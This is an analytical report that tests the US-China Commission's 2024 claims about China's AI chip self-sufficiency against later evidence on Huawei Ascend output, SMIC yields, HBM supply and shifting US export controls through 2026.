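# The US-China Commission's 2024 Judgment on China's AI Chip Self-Sufficiency, and What Followed

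## What the Commission said in 2024 and what it relied on

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body in the US legislative branch. Congress created it in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American national security, report on this each year and recommend changes in law or policy. The Commission released its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November 2024. The commissioners approved it unanimously, as Cleveland noted in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), and made 32 recommendations to Congress.

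Two of the report's judgments concern AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The Commission thought China was unlikely to make the most capable of these chips in large numbers on its own. It also expected US export controls to help the United States keep its lead in compute, the computing power available for AI. Both judgments appear in Chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*.

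### AI chips and the export controls of 2022 and 2023

An AI chip needs a design, a factory that can print it, fast memory and software, and different companies usually supply them. The American firms Nvidia and AMD lead in design but own no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of their advanced chips. Contract chipmakers like TSMC use lithography machines to print many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. A chip may contain one die or several. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use.

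Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process with a number in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. The newest processes need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), reached the 7nm generation with older deep ultraviolet machines. According to the Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative?*, this method costs more and is less efficient.

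The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Programmers need software to use the hardware, and most rely on CUDA, which Nvidia has been developing since 2004 for its own chips.

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is Ascend, a family of AI chips from the telecoms and phone company Huawei. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 chips in 2019. In 2020 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, effectively barred foreign chipmakers from producing Huawei's designs. Huawei turned to SMIC, and the successor chip, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022.

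That same month BIS extended its restrictions from particular companies to China as a whole. The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, or the tools to make its own advanced chips. But the rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower links that kept most of their processing speed for AI work, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this loophole on 17 October 2023 by removing link speed as a criterion.

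By then Chinese companies had bought a good many of these chips. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer 2024) listed stocks of A800s and H800s among the hardware that Chinese developers could still draw on in mid-2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek later said it had trained its models on H800s. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to the House science committee that the H100 was never legal to sell in China. But the country-wide controls did not cover high-bandwidth memory until after the Commission had reported.

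### The claims in Chapter 3

The Commission said the United States led in most of what AI development requires, including chips, compute and models. It put Chinese competitors around five years behind the global leaders in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips, the type that does the processing (p. 181).

The Commission wrote that China on its own was "not likely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips", at least with current technology (p. 186). It added that SMIC and the memory maker YMTC still depended on Western equipment. Older machines produce more faulty dies when a chipmaker uses them for advanced designs, and the Commission wrote that unless China solved this problem, it would probably not make enough AI-grade chips to meet projected demand (p. 186).

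The Commission wrote on page 188 that the export controls "will help the United States maintain its compute power lead" because advanced chips make it possible to build much larger and faster systems.

The Commission reported both Huawei's claims about its Ascend chips and reasons to doubt them. A Huawei executive had claimed that the Ascend 910B reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training large language models, and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests (p. 182). The Commission took this from a trade-press article, TechRadar's *Huawei claimed that its AI chip is faster than Nvidia's A100*. Even if true, the claim was modest, because the A100 dated from 2020 and Nvidia had since replaced it with the H100, which is about three times as fast by its specifications.

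As an independent check, the Commission used a June 2024 analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET compared Huawei's technical documents for the 910 and its successor, the 910B. The 910 has 30 to 32 active cores, the blocks of circuitry that do the AI arithmetic, while the 910B has 20 to 25. The rated speed of the best model still rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations a second. CSET traced 40 trillion of the increase to a faster clock and 20 trillion to an additional processing unit in each core. The remaining 20 trillion came from a change in how Huawei counted operations. Counted the same way, the 910 would be rated at 340 trillion and the 910B at 400 trillion, a gain of less than a fifth.

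CSET offered two explanations for the missing cores. SMIC's yield may have been so low that Huawei had to switch off faulty cores on most dies, or Huawei may have chosen a smaller die to fit more dies on each of SMIC's scarce 7nm wafers. The documents did not show which was right, but either would mean that manufacturing was limiting Huawei more than design was.

The Commission cited an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei was close to introducing its next chip, the 910C, which the company considered comparable to the H100. According to the report, Huawei faced production delays and might lose access to memory and machine parts (p. 182). CSET had found another sign of trouble, which the Commission did not repeat in its account of the chip. Early documents listed 50 cores for the top 910C model, but later versions listed only 24.

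Software was another weakness. Programmers in China complained of bugs in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA (p. 184). Huawei counted 1.8 million developers for Ascend and CANN, compared with four million for CUDA, and said that nearly half of China's large language models were trained on its system. The Commission did not test the claim about models, but advised watching Huawei's software closely over the long run.

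SMIC's 7nm process is central to all these claims, but the Commission wrote little about it. The pages on AI chips mention the process by name only once, in a quotation from CSET, and otherwise describe SMIC mainly as a large producer of "mature" chips, at 28nm and above (p. 185). According to the chapter, yield was the obstacle, but the Commission did not estimate what share of the dies worked or how many 7nm wafers SMIC could process.

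### The Commission's own qualifications

The Commission did not present Chinese failure as certain, and some of its evidence suggested that China could succeed. The most direct example was the recovery of Huawei's phone business. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from Google's apps and the licensed version of Android, and technology journalists feared irreparable harm. Five years later its phones were competitive again, with Huawei's own operating system and a Chinese-made processor that the Commission called "export control-defying" (p. 185). The Commission attributed the recovery to state support and privileged access to a huge home market, both of which also benefit Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

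China also imported $42.5 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, almost $15 billion more than Taiwan, the next largest importer, and another $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024 (p. 186). The Commission put state-led investment in the industry since 2014 at up to $197.5 billion (p. 181). The import figures are hard to interpret because more tools mean more capacity, but a country that imports them on this scale relies on foreign suppliers. The Commission noted that Chinese firms produced only about 1 percent of lithography tools. Much of the imported equipment was also for older kinds of chip.

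The Commission's forecast about compute relied on export controls, but the Commission also described a gap in them. A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia hardware in a foreign data centre, and because nobody exports the chip to China, the controls may not apply (pp. 192-193). The Commission cited iFlytek, a voice-recognition company under US sanctions that had rented A100s, and an Australian company that had set up a cloud service with H100s partly to serve Chinese customers. The United States had no comprehensive power to stop this.

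Finally, the Commission observed that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the AI infrastructure that the commercial market does (p. 186). If so, China could fall far short of commercial demand and still have enough chips for its armed forces. This limits what the production forecast can show about security, the Commission's main concern.

Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the Commission also asked for a task force, drawn from five departments and the intelligence agencies, to assess how effective the existing controls were.

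### How well the sources support the claims

The endnote for the sentence about catching up at scale cites one source, a May 2024 blog post by Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute. In *China's Evolving Semiconductor Strategy*, Goodrich (2024) placed China two or three generations behind Taiwan, South Korea and the United States in leading-edge logic chips, and expected it to remain a "fast-follower" that struggles to keep pace. That supports the view that China would not catch up in leading-edge chip technology, but his claim about volume was milder than the Commission's. He wrote that it would be "challenging" to produce enough chips for Chinese AI demand, and described techniques that might help, such as using older lithography tools to make 5nm chips and stacking chips. The post contains no data on AI chip output.

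The sentence on yield has a weaker basis. It cites Defense One's *Size isn't everything* (2023), a year-old opinion article by Matt Brazil and Peter W. Singer about the processor in a Huawei phone. Brazil and Singer reported an analyst's suggestion that 40 percent or fewer of SMIC's chips might be usable, where TSMC generally topped 90 percent. They also stressed that neither SMIC nor Huawei had released much data, and that it was unclear whether SMIC could reach commercial yields any time soon. The Commission turned this open question into a condition that China would have to meet.

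A phone processor's yield is also a poor guide to an AI chip's. AI dies are much larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect, which should make SMIC's yield for Ascend lower. But a designer can disable an AI chip's faulty cores and still sell the chip, as Huawei may have done with the 910B.

Even a firm yield figure would not settle the matter, because output depends on more than yield. A factory with a 40 percent yield needs two and a quarter times as many wafers as one with a 90 percent yield to produce the same number of good dies. That might ruin a commercial firm, but a government that wants the chips for strategic reasons can pay for the waste, as the Lowy Institute argued, provided the factory has enough machines. The shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity was therefore the stronger argument for the Commission's forecast, and CSET's analysis would have been a better source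 for it than an article about a phone.

The Commission relied on Triolo and Schaefer, analysts of China's technology sector, for its evidence on compute. They reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia processors, and that such numbers were "largely out of reach" for Chinese firms. The Commission quoted this on page 188 but left out their estimate that stockpiles and domestic chips would give Chinese developers enough computing power to train most models for another twelve to eighteen months. Triolo and Schaefer expected the shortage to have its effect later and to push Chinese firms towards smaller, more efficient models. Their account supports the claim that the controls would help preserve an American lead, but it does not suggest that Chinese developers would soon run out of compute.

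The five-year figure comes from *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (Ezell 2024), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The Commission quoted it accurately. In the body of the study, ITIF wrote that SMIC was "likely" five years behind leaders such as TSMC, so the figure mainly compares a Chinese manufacturer with a Taiwanese one. The American lead in AI chips depended on access to TSMC's factories as well as on American design.

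### Four claims that later evidence can test

The Commission gave no dates for its forecasts, no probability for "not likely" and no number of chips for "at scale". It also did not specify whether it meant Chinese or world demand. For compute, it could report only a Chinese government target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and a Chinese ministry's statement that the country ranked second (p. 188). The ministry gave no figure for the United States, so the chapter contained no ratio of US to Chinese compute from which to judge whether the US lead later grew or shrank.

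The Commission's phrase "current technology" means that almost any later Chinese success could be explained away as the result of something new. Its phrase "on its own" excludes chips that China obtains with foreign help, which matters because SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* later estimated that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of the controls.

With these limits in mind, the Commission's judgment breaks down into four claims.

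| Claim | The Commission's position | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic volume | China alone will probably not make enough high-end AI chips for projected demand (p. 186) | Chinese factories meet most of China's demand without dies from abroad |
| Technology gap | China is about five years behind in volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips (p. 181) | The gap narrows clearly in chips that ship in volume, not just in samples |
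| Total compute | The United States leads, and export controls will help it stay ahead (p. 188) | China closes in on the US total, or the lead turns out to owe little to the controls |
| Foreign inputs | SMIC and YMTC depend on Western equipment (p. 186), and China lacks a fully domestic supply chain for HBM (p. 188) | China makes advanced AI chips in volume with its own tools and memory |

These claims can be confused because people use "self-sufficiency" to mean three different things: the domestic share of the AI chips that Chinese customers buy, domestic output relative to what those customers would buy if they could, or independence from foreign tools and memory.

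These can differ widely. Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips in a year, domestic firms deliver 300,000, and export controls let in only 100,000 foreign chips. Domestic chips then make up 75 percent of purchases but meet only 30 percent of demand. Tighter controls would raise the domestic share of purchases even if Chinese firms produced no more chips. And if the domestic chips were made with Dutch lithography machines and contain Korean memory, China has gained little independence.

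Chinese policy pursues more than one of these aims. In Chapter 1, *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations (Year in Review)* (2024), the Commission described self-sufficiency as a broad goal of Xi Jinping's investment in manufacturing, alongside greater control over global supply chains (p. 34). The city of Beijing has a narrower programme, which pays companies part of the cost of domestic AI processors and aims for full self-reliance in AI computing hardware and software by 2027 (pp. 181-182). Such a subsidy directly raises the domestic share of purchases. It increases output only if SMIC can find the capacity, and it does not by itself replace the foreign machines SMIC depends on.

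## Huawei's Ascend output and SMIC's production after the report

By most outside estimates, Huawei produced far more Ascend chips in 2025 than US officials expected. But many of these chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so the totals are a poor measure of what China could make on its own.

### Estimates of Ascend production

Published figures come from officials, analysts and leaks, and they do not all measure the same thing. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two dies, so a million dies make at most half a million 910Cs.

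US officials gave the lowest figure for 2025, at most about 200,000 chips. SemiAnalysis called that number "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, later put the total at 800,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, also later, gave 812,000 in a table credited to the market research firm TrendForce. These sources are not fully independent, since Epoch AI took some of its other inputs from SemiAnalysis.

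IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg story that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis' figure for the same chip.

| Year | Ascend output | Source and date | What it counts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Finished chips, mostly 910Bs | Estimate after the event |
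| 2025 | At most about 200,000 | US officials, 2025 | Chips | Forecast ceiling |
| 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Finished chips | Forecast for the full year |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 | Finished chips | Estimate after the event |
| 2025 | 812,000 | TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware, August 2026 | Chips shipped in China | Market count |
| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 910Cs, using only Chinese HBM | Forecast |
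| 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc, September 2025 | Chips and dies separately | Huawei's plan |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 | Finished chips | Model forecast |

The planned 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 to 1 million chips, fewer than the forecast 1.5 million. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, and the remaining 400,000 dies would make another 200,000 to 400,000 chips.

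Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes" by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A full-size 910C supernode links 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would hold 384,000 chips. Some of those chips date from 2026, so this rough total does not disprove the officials' ceiling for 2025, but it fits the higher estimates better.

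### The dies that TSMC made

SemiAnalysis counted every Ascend chip that Huawei finished, including those with dies from TSMC in Taiwan, while the officials' ceiling probably covered only what SMIC could supply. This is an inference, but the number of TSMC dies was large enough to explain the gap between the estimates.

The dies reached Huawei through intermediaries that ordered them from TSMC and hid the real customer. Epoch AI named one of these companies, Sophgo, and put the purchases at roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024. Government officials told Gregory Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B, according to his 2025 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC had made 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The Commission did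 not mention these dies in its section on semiconductors.

A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 needed roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory. At that failure rate, Huawei would have used 2.6 to 3 million dies. TSMC could therefore have supplied the dies for nearly all the Ascend chips of those two years. SMIC did make some, but the production totals do not show how many.

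SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by about mid-2026. After that, Ascend output depends on SMIC and any factories Huawei builds for itself.

### Why yield matters: a worked example

The number of 910Cs that SMIC could make in a year is:

wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2 dies per chip

According to CSIS, SMIC was processing about 20,000 7nm wafers a month around the start of 2025, or 240,000 a year. CSIS gave the size of a 910B die as 665.61 square millimetres and calculated that about 80 fit on a wafer. A source told CSIS that 20 percent of the dies worked fully. The *Financial Times* reported 40 percent in February 2025, but CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that it might include dies that only partly worked.

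The table assumes that SMIC used every 7nm wafer for the 910C.

| | At 20% yield | At 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies per year | 3.84 million | 7.68 million |
| 910Cs before packaging | 1.92 million | 3.84 million |
| 910Cs after losing a quarter in packaging | 1.44 million | 2.88 million |
| Share of wafers needed for 200,000 finished chips | 14% | 7% |
| Share of wafers needed for 653,000 finished chips | 45% | 23% |

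Even at the lower yield, SMIC's 7nm wafers could have produced more 910Cs than anyone estimated for 2025. Low yield greatly reduced output, but the share of wafers that went to Ascend mattered as much, because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors and serves other customers. At 20 percent yield, reaching the officials' figure of 200,000 chips would have taken about one in seven 7nm wafers. That share is plausible if SMIC favoured phone chips, which are smaller and easier to make.

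A 20 percent yield is also less unusual than it sounds. According to CSIS, only about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's processors were free of defects when the company moved them to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020.

Huawei later switched to smaller dies, probably to improve yield. Epoch AI estimated that the two dies in the Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C, measure about 400 square millimetres each. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area, so a process that yields 20 percent at 665 square millimetres would yield about 38 percent at 400. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. Together, these effects would give Huawei about three times as many working dies per wafer, though each die would have less room for circuits.

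### SMIC's capacity and lithography

SMIC expected to reach 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, which would multiply the results above by two and a half. CSIS's sources said SMIC had stockpiled enough lithography machines but was held back by a lack of American tools for etching circuits, depositing materials and inspecting the results. The shortage of inspection tools also made it harder to raise yield. Huawei then arranged for SMIC to receive equipment bought by Huawei's Dongguan factory and two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun. SiEn and Pensun had told their suppliers they would use the equipment only for less advanced chips.

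SemiAnalysis' estimate was slightly lower, at 45,000 wafers a month for 7nm and below by the end of 2025, but it expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The estimate excludes Huawei's own factories, which could add more. These figures describe capacity, and SMIC may not use all of it. Supply was still short in autumn 2026. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said China's advanced factories could not meet demand for both phone and AI chips, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

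The lack of extreme ultraviolet machines limits how good SMIC's chips can be and how many it can make. With older machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several exposures, which slows production. Epoch AI put SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser, and Epoch AI did not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5nm this decade. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry instead, which it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030.

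### High-bandwidth memory

By September 2025 SemiAnalysis had concluded that HBM limited Ascend output more than SMIC's factories did. It calculated that in 2026 there would be enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, but enough Chinese-made HBM for no more than 300,000.

Until then, Huawei had relied on stockpiled foreign HBM. Chinese buyers had acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing restrictions in December 2024 and enforcing them. When analysts took a 910C apart, they found Korean memory next to the TSMC dies. Epoch AI expected Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

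The main Chinese replacement is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, which had shipped little HBM by late 2025. SemiAnalysis expected it to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. CXMT was due to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

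Huawei also reduced its need for HBM by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a query, when an AI model processes the whole prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but depends less on memory speed, and Epoch AI believes the chip uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already make in volume. The 950DT has faster memory for the second stage, when the model generates its answer piece by piece and has to reread its parameters for each piece.

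Huawei designed the memory for the 950 family itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but has given few details of its production. Even with its own design, Huawei needs a factory to make the memory.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how much the split helped:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
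| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

SemiAnalysis had predicted that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Its forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's, but it did not expect Huawei to sell so many chips without HBM. It had considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale use of leading language models. The higher total is therefore real growth in chips, but half of them suit a narrower range of work and another third still depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of Epoch AI's forecast, since it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

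### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The 910C delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to Notebookcheck. The H100 began shipping in 2022, and by 2025 Nvidia had moved on to its Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips can read 8 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.2 for the 910C.

The gap in arithmetic was larger in 2026. The 950 is rated at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) using 4-bit numbers, a compact format for running AI models, while Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, is rated at 13.5 petaflops. The 950DT comes closer on memory speed, with 4 terabytes a second, half the B300's rate. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, and at those prices the two offer the same memory speed per dollar.

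The Ascend 960 is due in 2027. 杨 (2026) reported in *2026华为全联接大会：昇腾960芯片提前研发就绪，超节点将采用NPO技术* that Huawei's 960 supernode will link 4,096 chips and deliver up to 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) with 8-bit numbers. That is just under 2 petaflops per chip, about the same as an H100. Nvidia's main chip in 2027 should be Rubin, which is about nine times as fast as the 960 with 4-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's figures.

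Nvidia also makes more chips. Epoch AI expected it to produce 5.9 million in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's 1.5 million would match the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. These figures are based on rated performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

Huawei is more competitive when it connects large numbers of chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 processors in one rack. A larger group has more total memory and computing power, and its chips can exchange data over fast links. This helps with models that can be divided into many parts, because each chip then holds and runs only a few of them.

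Larger systems have drawbacks, however. Every chip in CloudMatrix can send data at full speed at the same time, but Huawei could not maintain this in its next system, which links 8,192 of the 950s. That system groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod and eight pods into the whole, so data passing between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Software must keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

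Huawei's evidence for the benefits comes from its own simulation. 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, reported that building a 100,000-chip cluster from supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised the share of its computing power in use 2.75-fold. The baseline was a cluster of eight-chip servers, so the result does not show an advantage over Nvidia's 72-processor racks. Huawei said communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in such clusters. At exactly 40 percent, removing all of it would make training about 1.7 times as fast, so the 2.75-fold gain must depend on a larger communication share or on other savings.

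The links between chips also use a lot of electricity. Nvidia uses copper wires within a rack, but Huawei needs optical links to cover longer distances. Huawei developed a new optical part for the 960 supernode that it expects to save more than 550 kilowatts, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出*. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips. An analyst in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* argued that China's ample power supply helps make this strategy possible. Ample power does not relieve the shortage of dies and memory, because a system that uses more chips to make up for weaker ones needs more of both.

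### A larger market share and a shortage in late 2026

On 17 September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and the 960PR to the third quarter. The 970 is to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Earlier launches narrow the technology gap only if Huawei can make the chips in volume, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up.

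Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect, but that it fell far short of domestic demand. He urged suppliers to work faster and make more, 虎嗅网 reported. Xu did not give Ascend's market share or explain how Huawei had measured it.

The claim is plausible for 2026, mainly because Nvidia could sell so little in China. Its licensed sales of one older chip, the H200, made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Market estimates show the same trend but different numbers. Bernstein, an investment bank, put Nvidia's share at 66 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and forecast 8 percent for 2026. Tom's Hardware printed TrendForce figures that gave Nvidia 55 percent in 2025. But *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that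 TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers together only 34 percent of the AI server market that year. The two TrendForce figures probably differ because one counts chips and the other covers servers.

There is plenty of evidence of a shortage of Ascend chips. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August. Reuters found that price quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, and Bloomberg reported an increase of 60 percent. A single data centre planned by DeepSeek would need at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips, half of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

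Chinese companies can supply a high share of the country's AI chips during a shortage if fewer foreign chips arrive. In 2025 China received about 4 million AI chips, and Chinese companies supplied 1.64 million of them, or 41 percent. TrendForce expected Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If that rate applied to all 1.64 million, Chinese companies would supply about 3 million. TrendForce's forecasts for the domestic share ranged from 79 to 90 percent, which would imply a total market of 3.3 to 3.8 million chips. The domestic share would roughly double, but Chinese customers would receive fewer chips than in 2025.

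## How US export controls changed and how much compute China obtained

China's supply of foreign AI chips depended on both the US and Chinese governments. Between December 2024 and December 2026, the US government tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, loosened its controls on some Nvidia processors, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Meanwhile, the Chinese government rejected many of the chips that the US government was willing to let China buy.

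### Memory and chipmaking tools

On 2 December 2024, thirteen days after the Commission's report, BIS restricted sales of advanced HBM to all of China for the first time. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* called HBM a good target because three companies dominate the market: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

Sellers need a licence for memory stacks that transfer more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of their area, and BIS refuses these licences by default. In practice this rules out everything newer than HBM2, a standard from 2016, and sellers may not supply even HBM2 for AI chips. The rule applies to the Korean firms because they use American equipment, and the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with it.

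BIS also restricted more of the tools China would need to make its own HBM, and tools for multipatterning, the repeated-exposure method SMIC uses. It added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names firms that cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence.

The controls on chipmaking tools had large gaps. Many machines that can make 7nm chips are also useful for 28nm chips, so BIS restricted them only for certain buyers and uses. Sellers then had to rely on what their customers told them. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters.

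CXMT, China's main hope for producing HBM, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could openly buy American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Some experts also believed that Huawei had made Ascend chips at factories that BIS knew about but had not listed.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 with five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of the five companies' sales. Much of this trade was legal, and the committee wanted wider bans covering all of China. The head of Tokyo Electron's American business replied that sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules, and that he would welcome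 closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo.

The controls still had some effect, as SMIC's shortage of American tools in early 2025 showed. But the volume of sales shows that a Chinese factory could expand quickly even while depending on foreign tools.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, to stop China from obtaining American compute through other countries. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners would have traded chips freely. Most other countries would have faced limits on the total computing power they could import. BIS would have refused licences by default for China, Russia and North Korea. The rule would also have restricted Chinese use of foreign cloud services.

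After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. BIS never enforced it, so the cloud gap the Commission described in 2024 remained for another year and a half.

The administration changed course more than once on the H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. The H20 has less processing power than the H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running AI models. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export it, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

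The payment raised a legal question, because the Constitution forbids export taxes and a federal statute bars BIS from charging for licences. Some former officials objected to exchanging national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. BIS had already made one such exchange in July 2025, when it dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

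### The H200 and Beijing's resistance

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the processing power of an H100 and more memory. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it would review exports case by case instead of presuming refusal. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and Nvidia could send China no more than half the volume it supplied to American customers. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

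US officials appear to have wanted the sales to go ahead. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressed staff to approve them faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By July 2026, Washington had licensed more buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Yet Kessler told Congress that month that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

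Much of the delay came from Beijing. In 2025 Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington approved it. They effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China and accused the company of breaking antitrust terms. They also introduced their own import licences for the H200. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

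Chinese companies bought few H200s for much of 2026 because their own government obstructed the purchases, so low imports are poor evidence that US controls worked. The obstruction also raised the domestic share of purchases. Beijing was less willing to do without imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Congressional Research Service noted reports that China was pressing Washington to relax the HBM controls. China's policy appears to be to import the parts that Chinese firms cannot make while reserving the finished-chip market for domestic suppliers.

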